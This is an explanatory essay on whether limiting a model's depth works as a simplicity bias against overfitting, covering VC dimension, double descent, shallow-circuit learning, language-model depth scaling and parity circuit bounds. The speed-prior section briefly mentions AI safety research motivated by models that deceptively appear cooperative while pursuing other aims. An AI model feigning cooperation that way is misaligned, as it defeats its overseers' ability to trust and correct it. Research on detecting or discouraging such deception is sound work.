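# Occam's razor and circuit depth: does limiting a model's depth protect it from overfitting?

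## Circuits, capacity and overfitting

Occam's razor is the rule of thumb that, among explanations that fit the facts equally well, the simpler one deserves more trust. In machine learning, a program can usually find many functions that fit every training example but differ on other inputs, and textbooks have long advised picking a simple one. Depth, the number of steps that a model computes one after another, is one possible measure of simplicity. If two models fit the same data perfectly, but one takes three steps to compute its output and the other takes a hundred, is the three-step model more likely to do well on new data?

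The usual argument for limiting depth is that it makes a model less flexible. Extra steps let a model represent some functions with far fewer components. A model that can represent more functions can also fit more accidental patterns in its training data, and these won't recur in new data. Learning theory has made parts of this argument precise, but experiments since 2016 have cast doubt on it.

### Circuits and networks

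A circuit is a loop-free network of simple operations, called gates, that turns inputs into an output. For example, the parity function of four inputs, each 0 or 1, outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Three gates can compute it if each reads two values and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The gates can form a chain, in which the first combines inputs one and two, the second combines that result with input three, and the third brings in input four. They can also form a tree, in which two gates work in parallel, one on inputs one and two and the other on inputs three and four, and the third combines their results.

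Size is the total number of gates, which is three for both circuits. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is three for the chain and two for the tree. Width is the number of gates in a layer, which is at most two for the tree and one for the chain. The two circuits compute the same function, so depth is a property of the circuit and not of the function.

Depth and size also trade off against each other. Suppose the engineer may use only one layer of AND gates feeding a single OR gate, where gates can have any number of inputs and each input is available in plain or negated form. Parity on four inputs then takes a separate AND gate for each of the eight input patterns with an odd number of 1s. The depth is still two, but the size has tripled to nine, and the circuit is now close to a lookup table, which lists inputs with their outputs but has no rule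 connecting them.

A neural network is a circuit with adjustable gates. Each gate, or unit, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The units are arranged in layers. Depth is the number of layers, and size here means the number of weights. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the error on the training examples, while the wiring, or architecture, stays fixed. The architecture therefore determines a model class, which is the set of all functions the network can compute with some setting of its weights.

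### Two ways to go wrong

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use mangoes to explain the learning problem. A shopper buys and tastes a sample of mangoes, then wants to predict from colour and softness whether other mangoes are good. Each mango is a point in a square, and a model marks off a region of the square as "good". The training error is the share of tasted mangoes that the model gets wrong. The shopper cares about the error on mangoes still on the stall, and the generalisation gap is the difference between that error and the training error.

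If the model class contains only straight lines across the square, and the good mangoes cluster in the middle, every model in the class does badly, which is called underfitting. If the class contains curves of any complexity, some curve will wind around each bad mango in the sample and classify the whole sample correctly, including the mango that was bad only because somebody dropped it. This is overfitting, where the model fits accidents of the training data and so makes more errors on new data.

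The capacity of a model class is how flexibly it can fit arbitrary data, and the standard measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) defines this dimension in terms of shattering. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible labelling of those inputs, it contains a function that produces exactly that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if there is no largest.

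One example is the class of upright rectangles, where points inside the rectangle are labelled 1 and points outside are labelled 0. Four points arranged in a diamond can be shattered, because for any subset of them, some rectangle contains exactly those points. No set of five points can be shattered, because any rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points must also contain whatever point remains. The VC dimension is therefore four, even though there are infinitely many rectangles, because it depends on how many different labellings they can produce.

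The number of adjustable settings does not determine the capacity either. Sterkenburg and his co-authors cite Vapnik's example of sine curves with an adjustable frequency, a class with one parameter and infinite VC dimension. The capacity of neural networks does tend to grow with the number of weights, and the classical advice was to limit capacity. As capacity rises, error on new data should first fall, because the class gains better functions. It should then rise, because the class gains too many functions that fit the training data by luck. Plotted against capacity, the error should form a U-shaped curve, with the best capacity at the bottom.

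### The theorem named after Occam

For a class with finitely many functions, a short proof shows how capacity limits luck. Let H be the model class and |H| the number of functions in it. Let ε (epsilon) be the error rate that the learner will tolerate on new data, and δ (delta) the tolerable probability that the training examples turn out so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails. Let m be the number of training examples. If

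m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H that fits all m examples has an error below ε on new data.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the proof in a few lines. Call a function bad if its error is at least ε. A bad function fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). The class contains at most |H| bad functions, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

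The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of functions in the class and with the inverse of the failure probability. For a class of 2^100 functions, an error tolerance of 5% and a failure probability of 1%, about 1,480 examples suffice, even though the class is too large to list. Squaring the number of functions, to 2^200, raises the requirement only to about 2,870. Cutting the failure probability to one in a million, with the original class, adds fewer than 200 examples.

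The guarantee holds only if the learner fixes the class before seeing the data and the examples are independent draws from the same source as the future cases. Aaronson considers this last assumption the theorem's most serious drawback, because it excludes predictions about phenomena unlike any yet observed.

The connection with Occam goes back to *Occam's razor* (1987), by Anselm Blumer and three colleagues. The paper showed that a fast method for finding a nearly minimal hypothesis consistent with any observations is also a method for learning, in the sense Leslie Valiant defined in 1984. Minimal hypotheses are linked to small classes because each function in H can be described by a number, which takes about log₂|H| binary digits. Every function in a small class therefore has a short description, and a learner that always returns a short description is in effect choosing from a small class.

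In their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, Kearns and Vazirani contrast this with a learner that stores the sample in a table and answers "no" to everything else. The table fits the data perfectly, but its length grows in proportion to the number of examples, and nobody would expect it to predict new examples well. Their version of the theorem requires a description that grows more slowly than the data. As its growth rate approaches that of the data, the number of examples needed for the guarantee goes to infinity.

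Counting functions doesn't work for rectangles or for networks with continuous weights, because |H| is infinite. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, proved that the VC dimension can replace ln|H|, with larger constants and an extra logarithmic factor. They also proved that in the worst case any learner needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to the VC dimension, and that no number is enough if the dimension is infinite. Even for finite classes, their version can be much tighter. There are at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) rules that separate strings of n binary digits by a weighted vote, so counting them gives a requirement that grows with n². Their VC dimension is at most n + 1, which reduces the requirement to roughly n.

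All these results concern the class and not its individual members. Sterkenburg and his co-authors point out that the guarantee would hold equally for a small class made up entirely of intricate functions. Abu-Mostafa notes in the lecture slides *Learning From Data* that people who talk about simplicity usually have a single hypothesis in mind, while the proofs use the simplicity of the whole set. A depth limit improves these guarantees only to the extent that it makes the class smaller or lowers its VC dimension.

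### Restricting and preferring

A learner can favour simple functions through a restriction bias, which limits the functions it can return, or a preference bias, which ranks the functions it can return. Capping a network at three layers is a restriction bias because it rules out every function that three layers of the given width cannot compute, whatever the data. A hundred-layer network has a preference bias if its training tends to end at functions that three layers could have computed. With enough evidence, it may still learn a function that needs more layers.

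The classical guarantees apply most directly to restrictions on the hypothesis class. A restriction may exclude the right answer, and no theorem can show the learner in advance whether it does. Ranking the hypotheses in a large class by preference avoids that risk, but the plain capacity bound still depends on the whole class, regardless of the ranking.

In Vapnik's structural risk minimisation, the learner arranges its functions in a sequence of classes of growing capacity. It then minimises the training error plus a penalty that depends on the capacity of the smallest class containing the function. This is a preference bias supported by a theorem. However, the method gives up some fit for a simpler class, so it does not explain a learner that gives up none.

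### Two observations that upset the picture

Modern networks are often such learners. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image-recognition networks on images whose correct labels they had replaced with random ones, leaving no pattern to learn. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, an Inception-type network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training images. It scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would achieve. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, but scored between 86% and 89% on the test images, depending on which of the usual safeguards against overfitting were used.

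The architecture and training method were the same in both cases, so the model class had the same capacity. Yet the generalisation gap was around 90 points in one case and under 15 in the other, so the capacity of the class alone cannot explain the difference. The safeguards do not explain it either, since the network scored almost 86% with all of them off. Even on ImageNet, with about a million images and a thousand categories, a network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without any retuning.

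The networks in the experiment fitted the random labels almost perfectly, which a learner confined to a low-capacity class would have failed to do. This counts against a possible defence of the classical picture, that gradient descent reaches only a small part of the nominal class and that this effective class has low capacity.

Zhang and his colleagues also proved that a network with only two layers and 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n data points described by d numbers each. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than practical networks have. In their experiments, a network with a single hidden layer of 512 units fitted more than 99% of the random CIFAR-10 labels. Limiting depth therefore does not stop a network from memorising its training set if its width is unlimited.

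The other observation comes from *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), in which Belkin, Hsu and colleagues trained models of steadily increasing size, continuing well past the interpolation threshold, where a model first fits the training data perfectly. Up to that threshold, test error followed the familiar U-shaped curve, falling and then climbing to a sharp peak. Beyond it, test error fell again, typically to below the lowest point of the U. They named this pattern double descent. In one experiment, they trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes. The threshold lay where the number of weights matched the number of examples times the number of classes, at about 40,000 weights or some 50 hidden units. They enlarged these networks by adding width without adding depth, so the result does not by itself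 show what extra layers do.

Belkin and his colleagues explain this by a bias towards smooth functions. At the threshold, hardly any function in the class fits all the data, so the learner has to use one that does, however jagged. A larger class contains many perfect fits, so a training method that favours smooth functions can find a smoother one. In their example with ten data points on a line, a model with 40 random features fitted the points with a wildly swinging curve, while one with 4,000 features produced a much smoother fit. They call choosing the smoothest perfect fit a form of Occam's razor. Here, however, simplicity is a property of the individual function rather than the class.

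Both observations still hold for neural networks in 2026, though Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn collect some qualifications. Researchers had seen double descent decades earlier but had not named it. In 2023, Alicia Curth and colleagues argued that for several of Belkin's other methods, such as ensembles of decision trees, a better measure of capacity turns the double descent curve back into an ordinary U. They did not extend the argument to deep learning. The classical account also still applies in the many cases where a perfect fit does lead to poor predictions.

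The classical theorems still hold. They give a guarantee for every possible source of data when capacity is low, but leave open how a high-capacity class will perform on the data that people actually have. They cannbe extended to models that fit noisy data perfectly. If chance decides one label in ten, even the best possible model errs 10% of the time, so a model with zero training error has a generalisation gap of at least 10 percentage points, however much data it is trained on. Researchers still disagree about why such models predict as well as they do. Most of the proposed explanations appeal to a preference bias towards simple functions, which would make the functions that training tends to find matter more than the full set that a deep network could represent.

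## The case for restricting depth

For the most familiar neural networks, a depth limit lowers the capacity of the model class, as the classical guarantees require. Limiting depth also makes some functions much faster to learn, and experience with language models suggests that a moderate limit need not reduce accuracy much.

### Capacity grows with depth

The most familiar networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative sums with zero. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers lies between c·W·L·log(W/L) and C·W·L·log W, where c and C are constants. Practical networks have far fewer layers than weights, so the two bounds grow at the same rate. With W fixed, ten times as many layers allow roughly ten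 times the VC dimension, and the number of examples a learner needs in the worst case rises in proportion.

The effect of depth is easiest to see in a network with one input, because its output can be drawn as a line on a graph. Each ReLU in a single hidden layer adds at most one bend, so k units give at most k + 1 straight pieces. Stacked layers can multiply the pieces. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives an example in which four units produce a zigzag that rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, rises again and falls again as the input goes from 0 to 1. The first layer's output covers the full range from 0 to 1 on each of these four pieces, so a second layer that applies the same zigzag to that output produces a complete zigzag on each piece. Two layers therefore give 16 pieces, and L layers give 4^L.

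Ten such layers contain 40 units and 193 weights, counting the constant that each unit adds to its sum. They produce 4^10 pieces, just over a million. A network with one hidden layer and the same 193 weights has 64 units, so it can produce at most 65 pieces. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) compares what each layer does to folding. The layer folds its input so that several regions lie on top of one another, and whatever later layers compute appears in all of them, just as one cut through folded paper leaves several holes.

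A large VC dimension requires many different functions, and a zigzag with a million pieces is only one. Bartlett and his colleagues obtained many functions by storing labels in the digits of the weights. Suppose the inputs are divided into n groups of m. For each group, the designer writes the m desired labels as the binary digits of a single number and uses that number as a weight. The first layer selects the number for the input's group, and the remaining layers extract the digit for that input. The designer can choose the digits freely, so some choice of weights produces each possible labeling of the n × m inputs.

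Extracting the digits is the step that needs depth. As an m-digit binary number counts through its possible values, its last digit flips 2^m − 1 times, so the network needs exponentially many pieces to compute that digit. Bartlett and colleagues proved that m can be at most about L·log(W/L). In this construction, depth limits how many memorised labels the network can recover from each weight, and a depth limit is meant to remove this kind of flexibility.

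Their upper bound comes from counting, layer by layer, the patterns of outputs a network can produce on a fixed set of training inputs. The possible weight settings divide into regions, and within each region, every unit stays either on or off for a given input. The network's output is then a polynomial in the weights, and a standard lemma limits how many patterns of positive and negative values a set of polynomials can take. Each new layer splits the regions further, and the number of splits depends on all the weights up to that layer. A weight near the input is therefore counted about once per layer, while one near the output is counted only once. By this bound, a deep network with nearly all its weights near the output has little more capacity than a shallow one.

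Depth makes no such difference for threshold units, which output 1 if their sum exceeds a limit and 0 otherwise. Cover in 1968, and Baum and Haussler in 1989, showed that the VC dimension of a network of these units with W weights is at most about W·log W, whatever its depth. The proof counts the ways the network can label a set of inputs. Once the 0s and 1s leaving one layer are known, the sums in the next layer depend only on the next layer's weights, so each weight enters the count only once. If the designer adds units that pass their sums on unchanged, the VC dimension depends on depth again, because layers can then pass on numbers with many digits, which threshold units cannot do.

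Computers also limit the number of digits in each weight. With 16 binary digits per weight, a network with W weights can compute at most 2^(16W) different functions, so its VC dimension cannot exceed 16W at any depth. Real networks can therefore gain only part of the capacity that the formula assigns to extra layers. They also usually have far fewer linear pieces than the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proved that in a network with random starting weights, the number of pieces along a line through the input space grows, on average, only in proportion to the number of units. Its experiments suggested that the number stays far below the exponential maximum after training.

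The capacity argument shows that deeper ReLU networks can memorise more per weight, but not that a practical depth limit would bring capacity low enough to guarantee generalisation. For the image network that Zhang and his colleagues trained on random labels, even W·log W, which leaves out depth, is in the tens of millions, far more than the number of training images.

### Shallow circuits are close to simple polynomials

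Limiting depth can also reduce the computing time a learner needs. The classic result concerns AC0, the class of functions computed by constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Each gate may have any number of inputs, and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs to the circuit. Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993), in *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, gave an algorithm that learns any function in AC0 from random examples.

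They began by writing each function as a sum of parities. If inputs take the values 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, the parity of a group of inputs is simply their product. Every function of n inputs is then a weighted sum of 2^n products, one for each possible group. The majority vote of three inputs, for example, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The numbers in front of the products are the function's Fourier coefficients. Each one equals the probability that the function agrees with that parity on a random input, minus the probability that it disagrees. For a function with outputs 1 and −1, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. The degree of a term is the number of inputs it contains. In the majority vote, the squares of the three degree-one coefficients add up to three quarters. Without the degree-three term, the sum still has the correct sign for all eight combinations of inputs.

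Linial and his colleagues proved that shallow circuits resemble the majority vote in this respect. For a circuit with M gates and depth d, the squared coefficients of all terms above degree t add up to at most

2M · 2^(−t^(1/d)/20).

The bound becomes small once t is well above (20·log₂ M)^d. This threshold grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size M but exponentially with its depth d, so adding a layer raises it far more than adding a gate. Because the constants are large, the bound for a depth-two circuit with 1,000 gates falls below 1 only when t exceeds about 48,000, so it gives no information about such circuits with fewer inputs than that. Later researchers tightened the bound somewhat.

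The proof simplifies the circuit by fixing most of its inputs at random. An AND gate with many inputs will almost certainly receive a 0 and become constant, as will an OR gate with many inputs, because it will almost certainly receive a 1. The gates that survive at the bottom have few free inputs. The proof then fixes more inputs at random and applies the switching lemma, which Johan Håstad proved in the 1980s. The lemma shows that an AND of small ORs can then very probably be rewritten as an OR of small ANDs, or the reverse. The rewritten layer has the same type of gate as the layer above it, so the two merge and the circuit loses one layer. Repeating this leaves a function of low degree. Each round fixes most of the remaining free inputs, which is why the bound weakens so quickly with depth.

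Fixing some inputs of a parity leaves a parity of the others, perhaps with its sign reversed, so a term of very high degree usually still has fairly high degree afterwards. If the original function had much of its total weight on such terms, the simplified function would often have high degree too. The switching lemma shows that it rarely does, so the original function must have little of its weight on terms of very high degree.

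The learning algorithm needs only the low-degree terms. For each group of up to k inputs, it estimates the coefficient by multiplying every example's label by the parity of that group and averaging the results. To predict a new label, it adds up the estimated terms and takes the sign. There are roughly n^k groups, and k is a power of log n, so the running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n. Each additional layer multiplies the exponent k by a factor on the order of log n.

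Linial and his colleagues also showed that these functions are stable. For a random input to a shallow circuit of depth d, an average of only about (log n)^d of the n possible one-bit changes alter the output, whereas every one-bit change alters the parity of the input. This supports the intuition that a function computable in a few layers of AND and OR gates cannot depend too erratically on its input.

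The saving is mostly in computing time, though, and overfitting is a worry about the number of examples. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, points out that a learner allowed exponential time can learn any polynomial-size circuit, whatever its depth, from polynomially many examples. Shallow circuits can need even fewer examples. *Low-degree learning and the metric entropy of polynomials* (2022) showed that for a fixed circuit size, depth and accuracy, the number of random examples needed to learn a constant-depth circuit grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

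The algorithm also outputs the sign of a polynomial rather than a shallow circuit, and it works because the true function is shallow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, adds that the existence of a good low-degree polynomial does not establish whether a particular training method will find a useful representation. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect shallow functions to be easy to learn, but it does not settle whether a depth cap would help a network trained by gradient descent.

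### Random inputs and hidden codes

The guarantee assumes that every input pattern is equally likely. An AND of 30 inputs is then true about once in a billion cases, so the learner can ignore it. Under another distribution, the same AND could be true half the time. Servedio reports that without an assumption about the inputs, the best known method for depth-two circuits takes about 2^(n^(1/3)) time, and that no known method for depth three is substantially faster than brute force.

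Two papers from 2026 relax the assumption of uniform inputs. In *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes*, Chandrasekaran, Gaitonde and colleagues proved that low-degree learning also works for many Ising models, which are distributions from the physics of magnets in which each input tends to match or oppose certain others. Shallow circuits take about as long to learn there as under uniform inputs. In *Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models*, Feng, Yang and colleagues obtained similar guarantees for networks of dependent inputs in which each input interacts directly with only a few others. Their result covers networks that earlier work had excluded, where the number of indirect neighbours grows quickly with distance. Both results require fairly weak interactions. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend on each other strongly, so it is unclear how far the guarantees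 extend to ordinary data.

The choice of gates matters at least as much as the inputs. *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* (Kharitonov, 1993) showed that learning constant-depth circuits of threshold gates is as hard as factoring certain large numbers. This holds even if the inputs are uniformly distributed, the learner can ask for the label of any input, and it only has to do slightly better than guessing.

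Kharitonov's argument uses a generator of seemingly random bits. The generator takes a secret starting number, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a large number N, and outputs the remainder's last binary digit. It then repeats these steps on the remainder. Telling a long run of these bits from coin tosses is as hard as factoring N. A threshold circuit of constant depth, with some built-in values computed in advance, can produce the bit at any requested position. A learner that could use some of the bits to predict others better than chance could tell the run from coin tosses, and so could factor N.

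Servedio describes a later construction by Naor and Reingold that needs only five layers of majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. Units in a neural network can easily imitate these gates, so even with a five-layer limit, the functions that neural networks can represent cannot in general be learned efficiently. A quantum computer could undermine this argument by factoring large numbers quickly. In 2019, Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram, in *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits*, derived similar results from codes designed to resist quantum computers.

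There is evidence that AND and OR circuits are hard to learn too. Kharitonov showed that, under a stronger assumption about factoring, no algorithm can learn the whole class much faster than the 1993 method. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) gave evidence that even circuits of depth two and three are hard to learn on some specific distributions.

These hardness results all rest on unproved assumptions and concern functions that cryptographers designed to look random. Ordinary data may not involve functions like these. Deeper classes contain the same functions, so the results give no reason to prefer depth either. If the assumptions hold, however, a function can be hard to learn even though a shallow circuit can compute it.

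### Speed priors and the brain

A learner can also prefer shallow functions without excluding deep ones. A speed prior is a preference, set before the learner sees any data, for functions that are fast to compute. Time can mean total work, which corresponds to circuit size, or elapsed time when all gates in a layer run at once, which corresponds to depth. Other versions combine a program's running time with its length. Some AI safety researchers became interested in speed priors because a deceptive model would have to work out why it should appear cooperative as well as do its task, so a preference for fast computation might favour honest models.

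The human brain is a capable learner that performs few steps in sequence. Neurons take milliseconds to respond, and people can recognise a familiar object in a few hundred milliseconds, which leaves time for perhaps a hundred steps. The brain compensates with billions of neurons working in parallel and a very large memory. If this architecture biases what the brain can learn, it strongly favours wide, shallow computations, and people still generalise well.

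The brain is good evidence that a learner can do well with few serial steps, but weaker evidence that it does well because the steps are few. Neurons are slow for biological reasons, and evolution also gave the brain a lot of built-in structure, which may explain much of how people generalise. The comparison also fits quick judgements better than slow ones, since someone doing long division uses each result in the next step and can carry on for as long as the problem requires.

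A related argument is that the things a model has to predict may themselves be fast to compute. Animals and people evolved to act quickly on limited energy, so functions that are fast to compute may describe their behaviour well. Fundamental physics is a counterexample. The equations of quantum mechanics fit on a page, but simulating them can take an enormous amount of computation.

Double descent suggests an objection to speed priors. If faster models were always smaller, a learner that chose the fastest model able to fit its training data would also be choosing the smallest. That model would be at the interpolation threshold, where the double descent curve shows the highest test error.

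The usual reply is that Belkin and his colleagues varied the width of their networks but not the depth, so the narrow network at the peak and the wide one far beyond it took the same number of sequential steps. A learner that minimises depth could choose the wide one. This reply holds as long as width can grow. If the width is fixed and the learner removes layers until the network can only just fit the data, it may well end up near a threshold again. The objection therefore counts against preferring small models, and against preferring shallow ones only when something else keeps them small. A different problem is that a strong enough preference for few steps may favour lookup tables.

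### How much depth language models need

A depth limit would be hard to defend if it made models much worse. In early scaling experiments on language models, OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that, for a given number of weights, performance changed little over a wide range of width-to-depth ratios. If a wide, shallow model does about as well as a narrow, deep one, a designer can penalise depth quite heavily without losing much performance.

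Comparisons of shallow and deep models have to hold size fixed. *DepthBench* (2026), a set of controlled tests of language models, notes that adding layers at the same width also adds weights and computation, which makes it hard to tell what depth contributes. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the number of weights is roughly 12Ld² + 2Vd, where L is the number of layers, d is the width and V is the number of distinct words or word fragments in the vocabulary. Ignoring the vocabulary term, a model with half the width can have four times as many layers with the same number of weights.

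Recent results still favour fairly wide models but show that shape matters more than the early finding suggested. For *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 transformers with 17 million to 7 billion weights. A 64-layer model with 6.38 billion weights did worse than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. Its prediction error was 0.12 nats (a logarithmic unit) higher, which means it gave the correct next word or fragment about 11% less probability on a typical prediction. The deeper model also had 7% fewer weights, which may explain a little of the gap.

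Fahim and Karim estimated from the whole set of models that the best depth grows as the 0.12 power of training computation and the best width as the 0.34 power. By this estimate, a model trained with a hundred times the computation should be nearly five times as wide but only about 1.7 times as deep. They also found that beyond a certain depth, which rises with width, adding layers increases error even though it adds weights.

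Other researchers have looked for the best ratio of width to depth. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) reported that, as of October 2025, it was common to increase width and depth in a fixed proportion, but existing theory could not show that this was the best use of computation. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) estimated separately how much error comes from too little width and how much from too little depth, then calculated the shape that minimises the total. Three existing families of language models, Pythia, GPT-3 and Farseer, have shapes close to the prediction. On this account, a model of a given size has a best depth, and its accuracy falls if it is much shallower or much deeper.

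The best depth also depends on how the layers connect. *Depth Memory* (2026) compared a new design, LDM, with the standard transformer and a competing design, HC, varying the ratio of width to depth while keeping the number of weights fixed. With 400 million weights, LDM worked best at moderate ratios. With 1.6 billion, LDM's error fell steadily as the models became deeper and narrower, over the whole range tested, so a tight depth limit would have made its predictions worse. HC stopped improving with depth at that size.

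These comparisons measure how well models predict text under a fixed budget, and a shallow model can do better because it is easier to train. They suggest that designers can often do without very deep networks, but they are much weaker evidence that shallow networks overfit less, because the experiments did not separate the generalisation gap from training error.

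## The case that a depth limit is the wrong restriction

Critics object that a depth limit restricts the wrong functions. If a circuit can have any number of gates, the limit excludes no functions, so the learner can still memorise its training data. But a shallow model may need an enormous number of gates to follow a regular rule that a slightly deeper one could follow with a few.

### Two levels can hold any table

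Any function that turns n bits into one bit has a two-level circuit like the one for four-bit parity. The circuit is a lookup table, with an AND gate for each input pattern that gives 1 and a single OR gate that combines their outputs. Two-level circuits of unlimited size can therefore compute all 2^(2^n) such functions, so their VC dimension is 2^n, the number of possible inputs. Adding more levels cannot raise it.

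Restricting a learner to this class does not, by itself, give it any basis for predicting the output on an unseen input. For every function that fits the data and outputs 1 on the new input, another fits equally well and outputs 0, because changing one entry of a truth table leaves the others unchanged. The two-layer memorising network of Zhang and his colleagues shows that the same is true of neural networks of unlimited width.

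### The cost of parity

Parity on 20 bits is a simple rule, but a two-level circuit needs many gates to compute it. An AND gate that ignored one input would output 1 on two patterns that differ only in that input, and only one of those patterns has an odd number of 1s. Every AND gate must therefore read all 20 inputs, so it outputs 1 on only one pattern. Half of the 1,048,576 patterns have an odd number of 1s, so the circuit needs 524,288 AND gates. A tree of two-input parity (XOR) gates needs 19 gates and five levels.

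The finite-class bound converts this difference into a number of training examples. Suppose we accept an error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure. For the class of all functions of 20 bits, ln|H| is 2^20 × ln 2, or about 726,817. Adding ln 20 and dividing by 0.1 gives about 7.3 million examples, although only 1,048,576 different inputs exist. The bound is loose here, since a learner that only stored its examples would have seen 90% of the inputs after about 2.4 million random draws. But no learner could do well in general without seeing most of the inputs.

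Limiting the number of gates greatly lowers the bound on the number of examples needed. *Separating Circuits* (Xu, 2021) counts small circuits gate by gate. Each gate computes one of 16 possible functions of two bits, and each of its two inputs comes from a circuit input or a gate. With 20 circuit inputs and 20 gates, each gate has 16 × 40 × 40 = 25,600 possible settings, so there are at most 25,600^20 circuits. The natural logarithm of that number is about 203, which lowers the bound to about 2,060 examples. Some of these settings contain loops and many describe the same circuit, so the true requirement is lower still. The class includes both the five-level tree for parity and the 19-level chain.

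Two levels are an extreme case, and allowing a third greatly reduces the number of gates needed. We can split the 20 bits into five groups of four. The parity of all 20 is the parity of the five group parities, which an OR of 16 ANDs can compute. Each group parity can be computed by an AND of eight ORs, and so can its negation. These ANDs feed directly into the 16 ANDs above them, so the two levels of ANDs can be merged into one. The resulting circuit has 80 OR gates at the bottom, 16 AND gates in the middle and one OR gate at the top, for a total of 97.

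That rescue works only for short inputs. For 1,024 bits, the same three-level construction needs tens of billions of gates, while a tree of XOR gates needs 1,023 gates and ten levels. In general, computing the parity of n bits with d levels of AND and OR gates takes a number of gates exponential in n^(1/(d−1)), and Xu describes a construction that nearly matches this lower bound. Ajtai and, independently, Furst, Saxe and Sipser showed in the early 1980s that polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of levels cannot compute parity. Yao strengthened the result, and Håstad found the exact exponent.

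In *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean*, Wesonga (2026) gave a version of Håstad's proof verified by the proof checker Lean. As in the proof by Linial and his colleagues, each round of random fixing and switching removes a level, and the remaining circuit computes the parity of the free inputs or its negation. After d − 2 rounds, only two levels are left, and each AND gate reads fewer inputs than are still free. Such a circuit cannot compute parity, for the reason given above for 20 bits. Wesonga also built polynomial-size parity circuits from gates with a bounded number of inputs, and their depth grows only with log n. A depth limit that rises slowly with the length of the input would therefore still allow polynomial-size parity circuits, but a fixed limit would not.

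### Depth depends on the gates

These figures also depend on what a single gate can do. For example, *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) gives a two-layer network of threshold units that computes parity. The first hidden unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds these values with alternating signs. If seven inputs are 1, the first seven hidden units output 1, and the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 equals 1. With eight, the sum equals 0. Twenty hidden units are enough for 20 bits, and a small constant number of ReLU units can imitate each one.

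| Gates allowed | Levels | Gates for parity on 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| AND and OR, any number of inputs | 2 | 524,289 |
| AND and OR, any number of inputs | 3 | 97 |
| AND and OR with two inputs, and NOT | 15 | 76 |
| XOR with two inputs | 5 | 19 |
| Threshold units and a final sum | 2 | 21 |

So whether parity counts as a deep function depends on the kind of circuit. Anyone who proposes a depth limit as a simplicity bias has to say which gates count as one step and justify that choice. A neural network can compute parity with one small hidden layer, so the parity example is weaker evidence against depth limits on neural networks than it first appears.

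### Would a depth penalty favour memorising?

One AI safety researcher claimed that a strong enough penalty on depth yields a lookup table that memorises everything. A commenter replied that a table needs depth of order log n, whereas the function "return the last bit" has constant depth, so the penalty would favour the simple function. The researcher answered that realistic targets are unlikely to be that shallow.

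If gates can have any number of inputs, the original claim is nearly right. Every lookup table has two levels, and only functions that a single gate can compute are shallower. A penalty on depth alone can therefore, at best, rank a table equal to any rule that needs more than one gate.

With two-input gates, the commenter has a point. Checking whether an input of n bits matches a stored example takes about log₂n levels, and combining the results for m stored examples takes about log₂m more. A table of 2,000 examples of 20 bits each therefore takes about 16 levels, while parity takes five. (The commenter's "log n" is right if n is the number of entries in the table. A table covering every pattern of n bits takes roughly n levels.)

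The number of gates explains the difference. A depth limit can give a guarantee, but only where it forces circuits to be small. A circuit of two-input gates with D levels has at most 2^D − 1 gates in its tree form, so limiting the depth also limits the size. For five levels and 20 inputs, the tree has at most 31 gates and 32 input positions, which allows at most 16^31 × 20^32 circuits. Under the same tolerances as before, the finite-class bound requires about 1,850 examples, slightly fewer than for circuits of 20 gates. At ten levels it requires about 59,000, and by 24 levels the limit no longer excludes any function of 20 bits.

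The answer about realistic targets is harder to judge. Circuits of two-input gates can add, multiply, divide and sort in a number of levels proportional to the logarithm of the input length, so much useful computation is about as shallow as a table. For those tasks, whether the computation or the table is shallower depends on constant factors and on how many examples the table must store. The answer is more convincing for tasks that seem to require a long series of dependent steps.

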